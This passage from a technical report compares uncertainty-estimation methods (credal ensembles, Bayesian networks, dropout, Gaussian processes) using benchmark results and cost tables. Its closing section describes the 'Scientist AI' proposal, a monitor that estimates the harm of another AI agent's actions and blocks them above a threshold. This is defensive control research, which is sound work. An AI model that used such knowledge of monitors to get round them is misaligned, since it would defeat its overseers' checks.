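CreDRO is based on the idea that hard examples often come from groups that are rare in the training data and may become common later. It counts as built-in because it changes the learning rule, though it keeps the architecture. The engineer must choose the smallest share and the number of networks before training, but results barely changed when that share varied from 50% to 90%.

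Credal output doesn't have to be built in. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, produce it from one finished classifier. They add a constant $t$ to one class's logit on every training example and find how far $t$ can move in each direction before the likelihood of the training labels falls below a chosen fraction of its original value. Applying those two limits to a new input gives the lowest and highest plausible probability for the class:

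$$p_k(t)=\frac{p_k e^{t}}{1-p_k+p_k e^{t}}.$$

If the limits are −1 and 1, a probability of 95% becomes an interval from 87.5% to 98.1%. The intervals shrink as the training set grows, which doesn't happen with many evidential methods. But the formula depends only on the original probability, so, like temperature scaling, it can't distinguish between inputs with the same softmax probabilities.

### What early design can gain and lose

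The main advantage of building uncertainty in is that it can affect which features the network learns. SNGP can make the network keep differences between inputs that a frozen model might already have discarded. Tangsali and colleagues did something similar in their Gaussian-process model by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes lost distances.

Built-in uncertainty can also change what the model learns from each example. The prior in a Bayesian network discourages precise weights that the data don't support, and CreDRO trains some networks to focus on hard cases. SNGP, variational last layers and Gaussian-process outputs need to run the model only once per input, which suits a car that must respond within milliseconds.

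These benefits depend on choices the team makes before it knows how the model will fail. An unsuitable prior or kernel affects both the answers and the uncertainty. Most of the designs that need less compute also capture variation around only one solution, as dropout and SWAG do.

### Bayesian networks against ensembles

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then measured accuracy and calibration as the test data grew less like the training data. Deep ensembles did best on most tests. Variational inference looked promising on small image datasets but was hard to get working on larger ones such as ImageNet. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same pattern in later benchmarks, where Bayesian networks consistently did worse than ensembles.

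*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides newer but narrower evidence. The paper presents a software library with standard implementations of many methods. The table shows its regression results on two small datasets, averaged over five runs. Each entry gives the prediction error (RMSE) followed by a rescaled NLL, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Boston housing | Concrete strength |
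| --- | --- | --- |
| One network with a variance output | 2.32 / −0.134 | 5.69 / 0.134 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 2.24 / −0.047 | 5.69 / 0.122 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.26 / −0.074 | 5.95 / 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.04 / −0.139 | 5.67 / 0.093 |

The ensemble had the best NLL throughout, but its lead on the concrete data was small. On the housing data, even a single network with a variance output had a better NLL than the Bayesian network. The Bayesian network did better than the ensemble on a separate measure of calibration for the housing data, with an error of 0.035 against 0.071.

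Tests on time series gave mixed results. The Bayesian network classified food spectra more accurately than a four-member ensemble (77.8% against 66.7%) but lightning signals less accurately (83.1% against 85.8%). It averaged 16 samples per input, so it needed 16 times the computation of one network, while the ensemble needed four times.

These comparisons involve small models. Lafage and colleagues also ran larger tests on ImageNet and driving scenes, but without variational networks, and the library leaves out Gaussian processes because they are hard to scale. The results are therefore a good reason to start with an ensemble rather than a variational network, but they provide much less evidence about SNGP or other Gaussian-process designs.

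### How much do credal models add?

CreDRO's strongest results are in detecting unfamiliar images, and the comparison can separate the effect of training from the effect of the score. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100. The ensembles had 20 networks.

| Training | Uncertainty score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble | Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.906 |
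| Ordinary ensemble | Credal | 0.916 |
| Ensemble with CreDRO's training | Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.916 |
| Ensemble with CreDRO's training | Credal | 0.925 |
| Bayesian networks | Credal | 0.880 |

About half of the gain over an ordinary ensemble came from the credal score alone, which a team can compute from an ensemble it already has, without retraining. The other half came from the new training, which took only 5% longer for five networks. The credal Bayesian method did worse than the ordinary ensemble.

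CreDRO did better than credal scores from an ordinary ensemble when some training labels were wrong, although such errors might be expected to harm it because mislabelled examples also have high losses. When Wang and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels at random and used five networks, CreDRO's AUROC on the same test was 0.836, compared with 0.817 for the ordinary ensemble. Both were well below their results with clean labels.

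A comparison led by Kaizheng Wang, who also led the CreDRO work, weakens the general case for credal sets. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represented the same predictions both as a credal set and as an equally weighted collection, and tried three uncertainty scores for each. The predictions came from six kinds of model, including variational networks, dropout and ensembles. Neither representation was consistently better across 14 benchmarks.

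The choice of score often mattered more. When classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers, the equally weighted collection had an average AUROC of 0.766 with mutual information and 0.817 with a score based on how far the predictions lie from a central one. Credal sets averaged 0.780 with the gap between highest and lowest entropy, and 0.830 with the generalised Hartley measure, which reflects how many classes the set leaves open. CreDRO's evaluation used mutual information for the ordinary ensemble, so a better score for the ensemble might have narrowed CreDRO's lead.

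The entropy gap can give a wide interval the same score as a narrower one. With two classes, for example, the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1 both score one bit. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this problem, but its calculation covers every subset of classes, which means 1,024 subsets for 10 classes and over a million for 20. For rejecting likely errors on familiar images, the scores differed so little that the extra computation would rarely be worthwhile.

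### A Gaussian process for engineering simulations

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA compared a Gaussian process with dropout and ensembles on a much larger task. Their networks replace slow physics simulations by predicting the air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface from the car's shape. All three methods used the same main network and trained on 3,252 fastbacks, which are cars with a sloping rear.

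Unlike the Gaussian process that Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues fitted to a frozen network's errors, this one was built in. Its kernel and inducing points were trained together with the network's features in one run. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a team would get by attaching a Gaussian process to a finished model.

The table gives coverage against a 95% target. "Error ratio" is the typical size of actual errors divided by the predicted standard deviation, and should be 1. For the corrected columns, Tangsali and colleagues multiplied each output's uncertainty by one number fitted on 100 other fastbacks. The last column measures how well uncertainty separated estate cars from fastbacks.

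| Method | Error ratio, fastbacks | Raw coverage, fastbacks | Corrected, fastbacks | Corrected, estates | AUROC, estates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 1.25 | 90.0% | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.719 |
| Dropout | 4.27 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 0.650 |
| Ensemble of five | 3.05 | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.883 |

Before correction, dropout and the ensemble understated their errors by a factor of three to four. A simple rescaling fixed almost all of this on fastbacks. On estates, the correction worked best for the ensemble, which was also clearly better at detecting that the cars were unfamiliar. None of the methods could reliably tell fastbacks from notchbacks, which resemble them more closely at the rear than estates do.

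Little of the Gaussian process model's good raw coverage came from the Gaussian process itself. The model's total standard deviation averaged 9.35, but the part that depends on distance from the training data averaged only 0.89. Nearly all the rest came from a separate output that learned the typical size of the remaining errors. The dropout and ensemble models lacked this output, even though the standard ensemble recipe for regression includes it. Adding it might have removed much of their initial disadvantage.

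Two further tests compared the Gaussian process with dropout but not with an ensemble. In one, the networks predicted airflow around wings at steeper and shallower angles than in training. The Gaussian process's distance-based variance detected these cases better than dropout did (AUROC 0.914 against 0.773). But the Gaussian-process model's average relative error rose from 8.5% to 15.0%, while an ordinary network's rose from 8.2% to 9.8%. The Gaussian-process model's corrected uncertainty understated its errors on these cases by a factor of 4.7.

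The other test was to predict how car bodies deform in a crash. At the points that matter for passenger safety, the typical error was 59.5 millimetres with the Gaussian process, 30.5 with dropout and 31.6 with an ordinary network. In two of the seven test crashes, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, yet its uncertainty was no higher. With so few crashes the exact figures are unreliable, but doubling the prediction error would be a serious drawback, even with better raw coverage.

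An ensemble also gives several complete predictions of the whole surface, whereas this Gaussian process returned only a separate variance for each point. Engineers need complete predictions to estimate the uncertainty in drag, which is a sum of forces over the car. Errors at neighbouring points tend to go in the same direction, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. Calculating drag separately for each ensemble member gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as treating every point as independent.

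### Operating costs

The table summarises what each method usually requires in operation. Ensembles have five members unless stated otherwise, and the numbers of runs are typical of the studies described in this report.

| Method family | Memory | Runs per input | Held-out labelled cases | After a model update | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 5 networks | 5 | Scale, threshold | Train every member | Training run |
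| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network | 10–32 | Scale, threshold | Check the scale | Weights |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 network, 1 matrix | 1 | Prior variance | Recompute the matrix | Weights, training data |
| Temperature scaling, conformal prediction | 1 network, a few numbers | 1 | Essential | Recalibrate | Outputs |
| Sampled language-model answers | 1 model, often a second to compare answers | 5–10 extra answers | Threshold | Reset the threshold | Text |
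| Variational Bayesian network | About 2 networks | 10–16 | Scale, threshold | Included in retraining | Training run |
| SNGP, Gaussian-process output | 1 network, larger last layer | 1 | Scale, threshold | Included in retraining | Training run |
| Credal ensemble | 5–20 networks | 5–20 | Threshold | Train every member | Training run |

The main network in the car study has about 29.5 million weights, which take 118 megabytes at 32-bit precision. An ensemble of five needs 590 megabytes, and a variational version would need about 236. A server can handle that, but the same multiples would rule out most of these methods for a language model a thousand times larger. In the crash study, the Gaussian-process output added only 15% to the network's size.

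Delay depends on how many runs the estimate needs and whether they can happen in parallel. More runs make the estimate more precise: under idealised assumptions, a standard deviation from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 35%, and one from 20 dropout runs about 16%. Computing credal scores can add further delay. In the CreDRO tests, it took about 60 times as long as running the networks, because a general-purpose solver had to search each credal set for its highest and lowest entropy.

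Models with built-in uncertainty still need held-out data. Even the Gaussian process in the car study needed its uncertainty multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4, and any rejection rule needs labelled cases to set its threshold. Built-in uncertainty has an advantage when the team updates its model, because it changes along with the features, whereas a Laplace matrix or probe fitted to the previous version may no longer match. The team still has to recalibrate in both cases.

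Access often settles the question before any of these costs do, because only a model's developer can use the built-in designs.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building uncertainty into a safety system from the start. The system, called "Scientist AI", would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data and give each a probability. Another part would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

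One proposed use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the surrounding system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Suppose a theory with 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and a rival theory with 10% probability implies a 50% chance. The probability-weighted average is about 5.1%, so a 1% threshold would block the action. A system that kept only the more likely theory would estimate 0.1% and allow it.

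The proposal therefore depends on finding the rival theory, and variational Bayesian networks have done badly at finding plausible alternatives. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the approximation closer to the true posterior. However, their paper is a research plan and reports no trained Scientist AI to compare with an ensemble.

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), works out part of the mathematics by deriving upper bounds on the probability of harm. The method searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, which is safer than averaging over theories when the true theory has a low probability. Its experiments use only a small simulated problem, where computing the posterior is easy.

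Scientist AI would have built-in uncertainty, but it would be an add-on to the agent it checks. In principle, a developer could use it to check an existing agent without retraining that agent, provided Scientist AI could interpret the proposed action well enough to predict its consequences.
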